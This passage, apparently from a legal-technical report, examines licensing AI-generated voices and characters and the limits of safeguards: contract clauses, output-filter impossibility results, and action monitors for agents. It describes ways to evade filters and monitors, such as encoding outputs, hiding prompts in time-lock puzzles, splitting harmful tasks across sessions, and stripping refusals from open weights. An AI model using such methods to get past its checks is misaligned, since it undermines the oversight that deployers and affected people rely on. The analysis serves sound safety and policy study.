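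Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) concludes that courts may hesitate to grant sweeping preliminary injunctions. The publishers did get an enforceable order about measures Anthropic already had in place. A deployer will agree to such an order far more readily than to one covering every song its opponents own or may later acquire.

As of 24 October 2026, the main case was still undecided after three years. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that on 21 October the parties argued their motions for judgment without a full trial. They had still not settled how to categorize the model's outputs. At another hearing, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories were at issue.

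The same publishers filed a larger suit in January 2026, covering more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic objected that the complaint lacked "even a single example of any allegedly infringing output", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that the judge has since dismissed claims in that suit, again with permission to amend.

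### Disney's characters in Sora

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI (2025) and Disney announced a three-year licence that would let Sora's users make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal still depended on negotiating definitive agreements, so the announcement was a statement of intentions. Its wording is precise in some places and very vague in others.

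The restriction is most precise in describing what Disney was licensing, which was "animated, masked and creature characters" with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings, but no "talent likenesses or voices". Masked characters make the restriction easier to apply. Nobody has to judge whether a Stormtrooper looks too much like the actor, because the actor's face is hidden. It is harder to apply to Luke Skywalker and Leia, who were included in animated or illustrated versions, because a good drawing of Leia looks like Carrie Fisher. Voices are harder still, since a model that has learned from the films may well give Vader a voice close to James Earl Jones's.

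The licence excludes voices, so OpenAI has no permission from Disney to use them. If Sora produced Jones's voice anyway, OpenAI could not defend itself by pointing to the licence. But the exclusion is not a promise that voices will not appear, and it does not oblige OpenAI to run a filter.

The preventive obligation comes at the end of the announcement, where both companies "affirmed a shared commitment to maintaining robust controls" to prevent "illegal or harmful content" and to respect people's right to "appropriately control" the use of their voice and likeness. The announcement doesn't say how to measure whether controls are "robust" or who decides what is "harmful". Because the two companies share the commitment, it is unclear which of them would owe anything to the other if a gory Mickey Mouse video appeared. The stipulation at least tied Anthropic to guardrails that existed on a particular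 date. A definitive agreement could have supplied all the missing detail, and Disney's lawyers would presumably have insisted on some.

OpenAI closed Sora in March 2026, about three months after the companies announced their deal, and they wound the deal down. The early closure is a reason to specify in the contract which duties continue after a product closes. Users keep the clips they have downloaded, and a licensor may still want someone to handle complaints about those clips.

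### What replica laws require of the wording

California and New York regulate how some of these contracts describe the uses of a digital replica. Broadly, a clause can be unenforceable if it lets a company use a replica for work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, gives no "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses, and was negotiated without a lawyer or union representing the performer. The laws protect performers from signing away too much, but they do not require a deployer to prevent any use of a replica.

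They do, however, change how contracts have to be written. Bloomberg Government's *Digital Replica Legislation Demands Precise Contract Language* (2025), an article by two lawyers at the firm Glaser Weil, advises companies that the specificity requirement discourages catch-all wording and probably calls for language specific to each project. An older release might let a company use an actor's voice "in any medium for any purpose". Under the new laws, the company is safer listing the purposes, such as speaking the replies of a named companion app in friendly conversation, language practice and bedtime stories. Sexual conversation is not on that list, so the company has no permission for it, even if the contract doesn't ban it.

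According to the same article, how specific the wording must be depends on industry custom and on how far the new use departs from the "fundamental character" of the original performance. The article suggests that companies ask whether a use is so offensive that the performer would not have consented to it unless the licence named it. An actor who recorded cheerful phrases for a companion app would have a good argument that a general licence did not cover explicit role-play.

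A vague clause is therefore dangerous for the deployer too, which may have paid for a permission it cannot enforce, so both sides have a reason to be precise. But even a list of permitted uses is open to interpretation, and flirtatious banter could pass for "friendly conversation". It is also doubtful that a chatbot does work the actor would otherwise have done in person, since no actor could hold three million live conversations a year. When the article appeared in March 2025, no case law had settled what "reasonably specific" means.

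### Rewriting "never"

Suppose the maker of the companion app offers Nora Vance, the invented actor, a one-line clause: "Her voice will never be used sexually." The clause doesn't specify whose conduct it restricts, so it is broken if a subscriber records harmless replies and splices them into an obscene clip, even though the app produced nothing sexual. It also doesn't specify who decides what counts as sexual, and the word "never" extends it to every future model.

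A more workable version might have six parts:

1. **Behaviour.** A conversation is forbidden if the app, in Vance's voice or a recognisable imitation, describes a sexual act, expresses sexual desire, or carries on a scene that the user has made sexual. Medical and educational answers are exempt. An appendix contains 200 sample conversations marked "allowed" or "forbidden", as a guide to doubtful cases.
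2. **Judge.** A reviewer whom both sides appoint decides whether a conversation is forbidden. The company's filter decides only what to block.
3. **Users and attacks.** All subscribers count, including those who use role-play, code words or other languages to get round the restriction. Tests by Vance's own agents do not count towards the limit in part 5, but they do trigger part 6. Audio that someone edits outside the app does not count.
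4. **Versions.** The clause applies whatever model, instructions and filter the company uses, including changes made by a supplier. The company will run an agreed test before it moves the voice to a new version.
5. **Rate.** In a calendar year, no more than one conversation per million in Vance's voice will be forbidden, and no more than ten in total. Only conversations in which the subscriber sends at least three messages count.
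6. **Response.** Within 24 hours of a report, the company will block the method that the user found or switch the app to another voice. Within ten working days it will explain in writing what happened.

With the samples in part 1, the lawyers have to settle disagreements before anyone signs, such as when Vance's lawyer marks a long kiss "forbidden" and the company's lawyer marks it "allowed". Vance loses some flexibility, because she may feel differently about kissing scenes in three years. She also gives up the final decision, since the reviewer may decide that a scene she finds humiliating is merely romantic. In return, the company cannot judge its own compliance.

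Part 3 rules out Meta's defence that the offending conversations were "manufactured". It also addresses Anthropic's complaint about prompts from the other side's agents, because such tests can prove a fault but don't add to the count. The company takes on a risk it does not fully control, since 500 subscribers may try a working trick in one evening if someone posts it on a forum. A careful company would ask to count all uses of one trick within the first 24 hours as a single breach, and Vance might reasonably agree in exchange for the short deadline in part 6.

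At three million conversations a year, the rate in part 5 allows three forbidden ones. If the parties measured it monthly, each period would have about 250,000 conversations and a single forbidden one would exceed the limit, so the company would unknowingly have signed an outcome guarantee. If the company grew to 300 million conversations a year, the rate alone would permit 300 explicit scenes, which is why Vance wants the cap of ten. But at that size the cap amounts to one in 30 million, and the company might refuse it. The three-message minimum stops the company from diluting the rate by counting people who only open the app and say hello.

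Part 4 protects Vance from relying on tests of a model that the company has since replaced. It may also delay improvements, so her voice could stay on an older model that is easier to trick. A company that rents its model would need notice of changes from its supplier, or would have to keep testing for them itself.

Part 6 is the easiest for the company to keep because switching to another voice requires no judgement about meaning and no cooperation from users. Vance can also check it easily by opening the app and listening. A promise to act "expeditiously", the word used in the Anthropic stipulation, is not as easy to keep or to check.

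In exchange, Vance gives up the word "never", which is a real loss. Under the one-line clause, a single authenticated recording of plainly explicit talk would put the company in breach, however good its filters were. Under the six-part clause, the company could comply even in a year when three subscribers had explicit conversations in her voice, and she could demand only a repair and an explanation. If the contract leaked, she would also have to explain to the press why she had agreed to allow any such conversations. The longer clause suits an actor who mainly wants problems found and stopped. The single line may be better for an actor who expects to learn of a breach only when a recording goes viral and would then want compensation.

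She could also ask for both. The company would owe a payment if the model broke the "never" promise, and the six parts would set out the company's day-to-day duties. A company that believes its own figure of one in a million should be able to price this arrangement, because it expects to pay at most about three times a year.

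## What output filters can guarantee

If the maker of Nora Vance's app promises no more than three forbidden conversations a year, it will rely heavily on its output filter, the last check before a reply is spoken in her voice. A studio that lets an image generator draw its characters relies on a similar filter, which inspects the finished picture.

### How a filter decides

When the model writes a reply to a subscriber, the app holds it back and gives it to the filter, usually with the last few messages, because a reply like "yes, keep going" means little on its own. The filter, typically a smaller model than the main one, scores the text between 0 and 1. A higher score means the text more closely resembles the training examples that people labelled "forbidden".

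The app then compares the score with a threshold the company has chosen. If the score reaches the threshold, the app discards the reply and speaks a stock line such as "Let's talk about something else". Otherwise it sends the reply to the speech software. An image filter works the same way, but scores the pixels of a picture or a sample of frames from a video.

People expect a voice product to answer almost at once, so the company will be tempted to let the app start speaking before the model has finished writing. The filter then has to score unfinished sentences, and the app can't take back words it has already spoken.

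A filter can make two kinds of error. A *miss* lets a forbidden reply through, and a *false refusal* blocks a permitted one. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. In this invented example, the model writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are forbidden:

| Threshold | Misses (of 100 forbidden replies) | False refusals (of 99,900 permitted replies) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 500 |
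| 0.1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 99,900 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 stops four more forbidden replies and blocks 4,500 more harmless ones. Even at 0.5, about five in six of the blocked replies are harmless, because forbidden replies are so rare. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas a better filter could reduce both. Subscribers who ask about contraception or breast cancer will also get more than their share of false refusals, since the answers use many of the same words as the forbidden examples.

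Vance and the company will want different thresholds, because misses hurt her and false refusals drive away the company's subscribers. If a safeguard undertaking only obliges the company to run a filter on every reply, the company can choose the threshold. It could choose 0.99 and still comply, even though the filter would block almost nothing. Writing "0.5" into the licence would help only until the company retrained the filter, since the new filter might block quite different replies at that threshold. Vance would do better to specify how many of an agreed set of test replies the filter must catch.

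### The filter theorem

The bottom row of the table has no misses only because the app never says anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) works out when a filter can avoid both kinds of error. However well engineers build a filter, whether it can do this depends on the rule it enforces.

In their theorem, a *policy* is a set of forbidden outputs, and all other outputs are permitted. A *filter* is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns either "block" or "pass". It is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted one, and *exact* if it does both. A policy is *decidable* if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether any given output is forbidden. The theorem is that, for a model that can produce every finite string of characters, an exact filter exists if and only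 if the policy is decidable.

Half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the filter runs it and blocks whatever it reports as forbidden.

For the other half, suppose there is an exact filter. It needs a prompt as well as an output, so it can't yet judge an output alone. To judge a given string, we can try every combination of prompt and random choices in order until one makes the model produce that string. The search always ends because the model can produce any string. We then run the filter on that prompt and string. Its verdict is correct, so the search and the filter together decide the policy.

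If the policy is undecidable, every filter gets infinitely many outputs wrong. If a filter made only finitely many errors, adding a list of corrections would make it exact, which is impossible for an undecidable policy. So a filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. This is true even if the filter is a large language model, since that is still a program.

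#### A word list and a program

Whether a reply contains a banned word is decidable. A simple program can check by reading the reply one character at a time and keeping track of any banned word it may be partway through, finishing in as many steps as the reply has characters. It can also take a little context into account, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word follows it. A deployer can therefore honestly give an outcome guarantee that no reply will contain any of forty listed words, as long as the promise is about the text and not about what a listener hears.

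A deployer might promise that its coding assistant will never write a program that deletes the user's files when run. A program may do a long calculation first and delete the files only if the calculation finishes. To classify that program correctly, the filter has to determine whether the calculation will finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program.

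Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a neat example. A program checks the even numbers, one after another, for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does the forbidden thing only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong. Watching a program run can prove that it breaks the rule, but for some safe programs no amount of watching is enough to clear them. (Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor able to stop each action as the program attempts it avoids this difficulty.)

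### What the theorem leaves possible

Vance needs only a sound filter, not an exact one, because her outcome guarantee covers only sexual replies and nobody has promised her that the app will answer every harmless question. The theorem allows sound filters for any policy, since the company can always block more. But over-blocking may do more than inconvenience subscribers. Amer and colleagues warn against treating it as the harmless kind of error, because a blocked reply may contain a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. If a subscriber tries to describe a sexual assault and gets the reply "Let's talk about something else", the company has honored Vance's contract but badly failed the subscriber.

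Real products also limit the length of a reply, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The limit makes the number of possible replies finite, so a table could in principle list every forbidden one, and a filter that checked replies against the table would be exact. In practice, there are far too many possible replies for anyone to write the table. Amer and colleagues add that, for an undecidable policy, no general method can take a length limit and produce the right filter for it.

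Finite limits on memory and running time make it possible to check otherwise uncheckable rules about programs, but the check may be hopelessly slow. In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) show that, under such limits, an algorithm can decide whether an agent (a model that can run programs) is safe. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. Pérez-Acle similarly finds that when only running time is limited, a checker that is always right must, for some programs, spend nearly the whole time limit on the check.

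The theorem also gives no minimum for the average error. It concerns how many strings a filter gets wrong, and those infinitely many strings might all be ones that no user will ever see. Amer and colleagues show this with a filter built from a finite set of replies that makes up, say, 99.9% of what the model produces in ordinary use. The filter passes the permitted replies in the set and blocks everything else, so it never passes a forbidden reply and makes a false refusal less than once in a thousand replies. Someone would have to label the whole set correctly, which is feasible for a bank's bot that mostly gives opening hours but not for a companion app, where people rarely have the same conversation twice.

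Attackers are a bigger worry than the average case. In Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases came from deliberate design and seldom from chance. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the damage. Let α be the share of uses that come from an attacker, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss from one such output. The expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the filter works on everyone else. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in fifty works, and each success costs Vance $5,000, the expected loss is at least one cent per conversation, or $30,000 over three million conversations.

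Amer and colleagues conclude that a ban defined by meaning or effect is better written as a rate guarantee, which states the tolerated error rate, the kind of use and the kind of attacker. That is good advice for the deployer. For the licensor, the theorem is a weaker argument than it may seem, because a company that cites it to avoid promising "never" is really saying that it doesn't want to over-block.

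### Whether it applies to "no sexual content"

The theorem assumes a policy that already classifies every output as forbidden or permitted. A rule such as "No sexual content" doesn't do this until someone decides the doubtful cases, and Amer and colleagues treat writing the policy as a separate matter. Their policies also classify outputs regardless of the prompt, so "Take it off slowly" would have to be always forbidden or always permitted, unless one treats the whole conversation as the output.

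Suppose the parties do that, and a reviewer could give a fixed verdict on every conversation up to the app's maximum length. The list of forbidden conversations would then be finite, so an exact filter for Vance's rule would be computable. But the reviewer can't read every possible conversation, so the company's filter has to generalise from the few thousand that people have labelled, and it will sometimes generalise wrongly.

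Human disagreement also limits what a filter can guarantee. Suppose Vance's lawyer and the company's lawyer each label the same 1,000 borderline replies and disagree on sixty. Whatever the filter does with each of those sixty, one lawyer will call it an error, so at least one of them will count thirty or more errors. More computing power or a cleverer design can't lower that minimum, but the parties can lower it by writing a better definition or by agreeing that one person's verdict is final, as in the longer version of Vance's clause.

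Most of the misses that make the news are clear-cut, though. The scenes that The Wall Street Journal's testers got from Meta AI were plainly explicit, and a filter could in principle have caught nearly all of them. Neither undecidability nor vagueness excuses a company for missing such conversations.

### Content in code and in pieces

A user who knows about the filter can ask for the forbidden content in a form that the filter won't recognise. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved that this works even when replies have a maximum length. They assume that the model can follow instructions to transform its output, for example by encrypting it, and that the user knows how to reverse the transformation. They also count an encrypted recipe for a weapon as forbidden if the recipient can decrypt it.

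Suppose a filter permits some strings and forbids others. For any permitted string, there is some code that turns a forbidden string into it. The filter has no information about which codes the user has in mind, so any innocent-looking reply might be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that must rule out every encoded version has to block everything, and the only other consistent policy is to allow everything. Amer and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict their finding that exact filters exist for short outputs. Their theorem uses a fixed list of forbidden strings, whereas for Glukhov and colleagues, what is forbidden depends on what the recipient can decode.

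The proof is a serious problem for promises about information. A weapons recipe is just as dangerous after decryption, and a music publisher would presumably object to lyrics that a user can restore with one click. The proof matters much less to Vance, who fears recognisable speech. If the app reads out encrypted letters in her voice, listeners will hear gibberish, which won't embarrass her. Euphemism is a more realistic threat because listeners understand it as well as the user does. A filter can learn the common euphemisms, but users think up new ones.

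Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts," in which a user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them elsewhere. Their example is ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each of its functions can have legitimate uses, so even an exact filter would pass every reply if it inspected them one at a time.

Experiments suggest that splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts works well against current safeguards. Franco and Gershenson cite a study by Kothamasu and colleagues in which models refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of harmful tasks when given each task whole. When the researchers split the tasks and ran each part in a separate session, the refusal rate fell to between 5.5% and 16.6%. The study measured refusals, which are mostly a product of training. However, a filter that checks each session separately would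 also miss the connection between the parts. A deployer can watch for patterns across a user's account, but that means keeping and comparing conversations that the user may have thought were private.

The equivalent trick in a voice licence is to splice harmless recordings together. No output filter can prevent this, and the longer version of Vance's clause excludes it.

### Filters that would take too long to run

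A filter can exist in theory and still be useless because it would take a thousand years to classify a single text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to show that this can happen with filters on prompts and on outputs.

Their construction replaces the random numbers a language model uses to pick its words with an encrypted message. If the message looks just as random, the resulting text reads like any other. Someone with a copy of the same model can work backwards from the words to the numbers and recover the message. To stop the filter from recovering it too, Ball and colleagues lock the message inside a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to make but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to solve. If the filter runs much faster than the main model, as commercial filters nearly always do, the model can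 solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request, while the filter detects only a harmless prompt.

Their theorem on output filters is stronger in one way, because it also covers filters that run for longer than the model. They show that for any language model, there is a second model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart.

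The second model is artificial. It was built to hide harm, and the standard of harm was chosen to match it. Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, but argue that other security flaws that looked contrived have later caused real losses. Their example is the $60 million that thieves took from the Ethereum cryptocurrency network in 2016.

How much this should worry a deployer depends on what it has promised. Ball and colleagues observe that an output filter is trivial to build if the harm is easy to recognise in the output. Anyone who hears an explicit scene in Vance's voice can recognise it, so their output theorem has little bearing on her licence. It matters more to a bank that promises regulators its planning assistant will never recommend unlawful discrimination. Ball and colleagues give the example of a cost-cutting business plan that quietly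 leads a company to exclude certain kinds of client. A reader may not see the harm in such a plan until somebody carries it out.

#### Whether the cryptography still holds

All of these proofs except one simple case depend on unproved assumptions in cryptography, a field that was unsettled in 2026. In October, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis held that the worst cases of satisfiability, a basic logic problem, take exponential time to solve (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

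Ball and colleagues never rely on that hypothesis. In the version of their theorem where the model and the attacker share a secret key, they assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Cryptography from Lossy Reductions* set out conditions under which the hypothesis would guarantee such functions, but the hypothesis, now refuted, can no longer be used to prove that they exist. It concerned the hardest instances of a problem, whereas cryptography needs problems that are hard when a computer generates them at random. An algorithm that beats exponential time can also still be far too slow to break a code.

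In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected schemes. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves is affected, according to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

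The main time-lock puzzle in Ball and colleagues' proof uses RSA numbers. The maker multiplies two large primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver is given a number *r* and has to find the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2ᵗ is divided by *n*. Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can take a shortcut. Everyone else has to start from *r* and square *t* times in sequence, keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. If the undisclosed weakness makes it easy to recover *p* and *q* from *n*, a filter could take the shortcut too, and this version of the proof would fail.

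The conclusion would probably hold under other mathematical assumptions. Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on lattices, a different area of mathematics that also underlies the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI state that the new weaknesses do not affect those standards. Anthropic had separately published four papers on lattices a few days earlier. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one describes a new quantum attack that would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three support the security of lattice systems. The exception is a single hidden prompt encrypted with a random key that is as long as the prompt and that the attacker and the model already share. This encryption needs no assumption, so no advance in mathematics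 can break it.

### Measured strength

Since theory sets no minimum error rate, a deployer has to measure how well its filter works. The best-documented filters guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. In early 2025, Anthropic published figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter both prompts and outputs. It trained them on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. On 10,000 machine-written attack prompts, a Claude model gave forbidden help 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by about 24%.

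Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the safeguards for nearly any forbidden request. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a later version in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge within about a week. In January 2026 the company described a redesigned system that scores each reply together with the conversation that led to it, and reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

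In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. But finding them was getting harder. For biological misuse, the testers needed about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

Seven hours of expert work is an obstacle to most people, but it protects less once one person succeeds and shares the method. Vance's company also can't assume its filter would do as well. Weapons chemistry is a narrow technical subject that few customers raise, so a filter can be strict about it and bother hardly anyone. Flirtation, romance and talk about bodies are much of what people want from a companion app, so an equally strict filter would interrupt far more harmless conversations. The 4.4% is a share of attacks, not of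 all use. If 1,000 subscribers a year attacked the app and the filter did as well as Anthropic's did in that test, about 44 would succeed, far more than the three the company has promised.

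## Limiting what the system is able to do

A filter lets the model write a forbidden reply and then tries to catch it. The maker of Nora Vance's app could instead build a product that cannot produce the reply, just as a microwave oven cannot run with its door open, whatever the cook intends. But the product would also lose every permitted use that needs the same ability.

### Four designs for a licensed voice

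The table lists the designs from strictest to loosest, where a stricter design leaves less to chance or judgement once the product is running.

| Design | What the company can guarantee | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build the replica | Its product contains no copy of Vance's voice | Somebody else imitates her | There is no product in her voice |
| Play only approved recordings | The app plays nothing in her voice that she did not record for it | A harmless recording answers an obscene question | Free conversation |
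| Human approval before release | No new audio goes out until her agent approves it | The agent misses something | Live replies |
| Keep the voice model on a server with an off switch | The voice stops within a stated time of an order | Anything the app says before then | Offline use, and subscribers can lose the voice overnight |

The first design is not enough if the product can copy any voice from a sample. Bryan Cranston never enrolled in Sora, but users generated him anyway. The company therefore has to leave out both Vance's voice and the means of adding voices. Microsoft did something like this with a small speech model called VibeVoice-Realtime. According to AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a page that redistributes Microsoft's speech models, the model comes with 25 preset voices, and Microsoft does not publish the component needed to make more. A subscriber with a recording of Vance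 would have no ready way to add her voice to the model.

#### Approved recordings

Dimensions in Testimony, a project of the USC Shoah Foundation, is the best-documented system that plays only recordings. It lets museum visitors question a Holocaust survivor on a screen. Each survivor answers about 1,000 questions on camera, and the foundation stores each answer as a separate clip. Software then plays the clip that best matches a visitor's question. The foundation promises survivors and their families that it will not edit or alter the answers, and it can keep that promise because the software only chooses clips and never composes a sentence. Gamber (2025), in *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*, counts more than a dozen museums that use the recordings.

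Making the recordings takes a lot of work. One survivor, Halina Zimm, was filmed for six hours a day over five days, according to Reflector News' *Dimensions in Testimony*. The recordings also leave gaps. In *New Dimensions in Testimony*, Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015) tested an early version with more than 1,700 recorded statements. These contained an answer to 95% of visitors' questions, but the software found an appropriate one only a little over two thirds of the time. When its confidence fell below a threshold, it played a recorded line that asked the visitor to repeat the question or changed the subject. Today's language models could probably choose much better, but if they can only choose from recordings, they can't give an answer that nobody recorded. The same number of recordings would also cover much less of the conversation in a companion app, because subscribers want to talk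 about their own day, while museum visitors ask about one person's life.

This design supports an outcome guarantee. A program can check every file against the approved list before playing it, and Vance could listen to 1,000 clips of twenty seconds each in under six hours. But the guarantee covers only her words, not what they mean in context. If a subscriber types something obscene and the app plays "I'd love to", Vance has taken part in a sexual conversation, even though none of her words are sexual. The company can make this much less likely by replacing short answers with sentences that name their subject, such as "I'd love to hear about your garden".

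A mixed design would keep more of the product. Vance could record greetings and bedtime stories, and a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular could say everything else. Subscribers would notice the change of voice, and some would dislike it.

#### Approval and the off switch

ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic speech, requires human approval for commercial projects in its marketplace for famous voices. A brand submits a request describing the format, audience and intended use, and the rights holder must approve it and sign terms before ElevenLabs generates any audio, according to PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History's Most Famous Voices*. People can also listen to content in these voices through the company's Reader app, The Decoder's *ElevenLabs opens a marketplace for iconic AI voices* reports.

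Approving a project is a weaker safeguard than approving the finished audio. If Vance's agent heard every recording before anyone else did, the company could accept even a vague rule, such as "nothing that demeans her", because the person interpreting the rule would also decide what goes out. This would work for an advertisement or an audiobook, but not for three million live conversations a year. If each lasted ten minutes, they would total 500,000 hours, enough to occupy about 250 full-time listeners, and subscribers would have to wait for every reply.

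Keeping the voice model on the company's own server limits how long a fault can continue, but doesn't by itself prevent one. The company can promise that the app will stop speaking as Vance within an hour of her agent's call. Recordings subscribers have already made will remain in circulation, and shutting off the model works only if nobody else has a copy.

### Removing training material

Developers can also try to keep an ability out of the model by removing the material that teaches it. In October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reports that the cuts covered the text the model learned from and the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding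 at tasks. Moonshot wanted to keep the model's general coding skill.

Moonshot also trained a similar version without the cuts, so it could measure their effect. Its test asked the models to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
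| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The removal roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the removal had scored 57 percentage points higher than K3, so the removal erased only about a sixth of that gain. This is probably because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming. A model that can find a bug to fix it has most of the skills needed to exploit it.

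A promise that K3.1 Pro can't hack would be false. Moonshot aimed more modestly to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The cuts achieved this by bringing the model below DeepSeek's, which it would otherwise have beaten. A developer can back a comparative promise like this with a test, but it offers little comfort to someone whose server the model breaks into.

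Removing material from the training data should work best for things that a model can't work out from its other knowledge. A model that has never encountered a song will almost certainly not reproduce three verses of it, unless a user pastes in the lyrics or the product looks them up. But to keep the song out of the training data, the developer has to find every copy, including the ones in fan forums and reviews. Sexual conversation, like hacking, is harder to remove because a model can work it out from other knowledge, in this case of romance, anatomy and everyday talk, and a companion app would work poorly without all of these.

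Removing Vance's own recordings from a speech model's training data would also give her only limited protection, because many such models can copy a voice they weren't trained on from a short clip that the user supplies.

### Publishing the weights

Moonshot had to make its cuts before release because it would have little control afterwards. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can filter replies, ban users and withdraw the model. Baptista explains that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. It can release a corrected version later, but users don't have to switch to it.

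According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released its speech model VibeVoice-TTS to the public on 25 August 2025. The model could produce up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Eleven days later, on 5 September, Microsoft removed the code after finding people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

That was long enough for someone to copy the model. AEmotion Studio still offers a larger version of it, taken from a copy uploaded the day before Microsoft withdrew it. Other people had restored the missing code. No one had to leak or steal anything, because Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change it.

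Microsoft's usage terms excluded impersonating a voice without recorded consent, and the model added a spoken notice that AI had generated the audio. The terms restrain only people who choose to follow them, and anyone with an audio editor can cut the notice. People can also remove safeguards inside the weights, and they already circulate "abliterated" versions of open language models, altered to suppress refusals.

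A developer that publishes weights therefore can't keep a promise about what the model will do when other people run it, but it can still make promises about its own service. Vance's company could build on an open-weight language model and still keep a safeguard undertaking, because strangers' copies of that model don't contain her voice. The file that does contain her voice is the dangerous one, so her licence should forbid the company to publish it or pass it to a supplier without her consent, and should require the company to delete it when the licence ends. If the file leaks, an off switch on the company's server will not stop the copies.

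### Monitoring what an agent does

The prospects are better for AI agents, which act by calling tools, such as programs that send an email, make a payment or delete a file. A deployer can put a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor checks each action before the agent takes it and either allows the action or stops the agent.

Amer and colleagues prove a result for monitors that matches their theorem on filters. They treat a rule as a set of forbidden sequences of actions, where adding actions to a forbidden sequence can't make it acceptable. An exact monitor stops every action that would complete a forbidden sequence and no others. Such a monitor exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

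Most rules about actions pass this test easily. No filter can exactly enforce a promise that a coding assistant will never write a program that deletes the user's files, but a monitor can let the program run and block any attempt to delete them, without having to predict what the program will do. A monitor can also enforce rules that depend on earlier actions. To limit a shop's refund bot to £500 a day, for example, it keeps a running total and blocks any refund that would take the total over the limit.

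The company can guarantee that no program will delete files while running under the monitor, but not that the assistant will never write such a program. If the user copies the program to another computer and runs it there, the monitor can't stop it. Stopping an agent midway can also cause trouble, for example when it has cancelled one flight but not yet booked the replacement.

#### Checking the monitor itself

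Monitors are software and can have bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes proving mathematically that the layer around an agent produces only permitted effects. Their proof covers any action the model might output, so it makes no assumption about the agent's goals or intelligence.

Formal verification has been tried on PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents. The proofs showed that the agent could read files only inside one folder, could call only approved tools, and had to stop after a set number of steps. Language models wrote the formal rules and the proofs, and the proof checker Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the program.

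Such a guarantee is stronger when the permitted actions are narrower. If they include "run any command on this computer", proving that the agent can only take permitted actions rules out almost nothing. But narrowing them also makes the agent less flexible, because it can't take other kinds of action even when a task calls for them.

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

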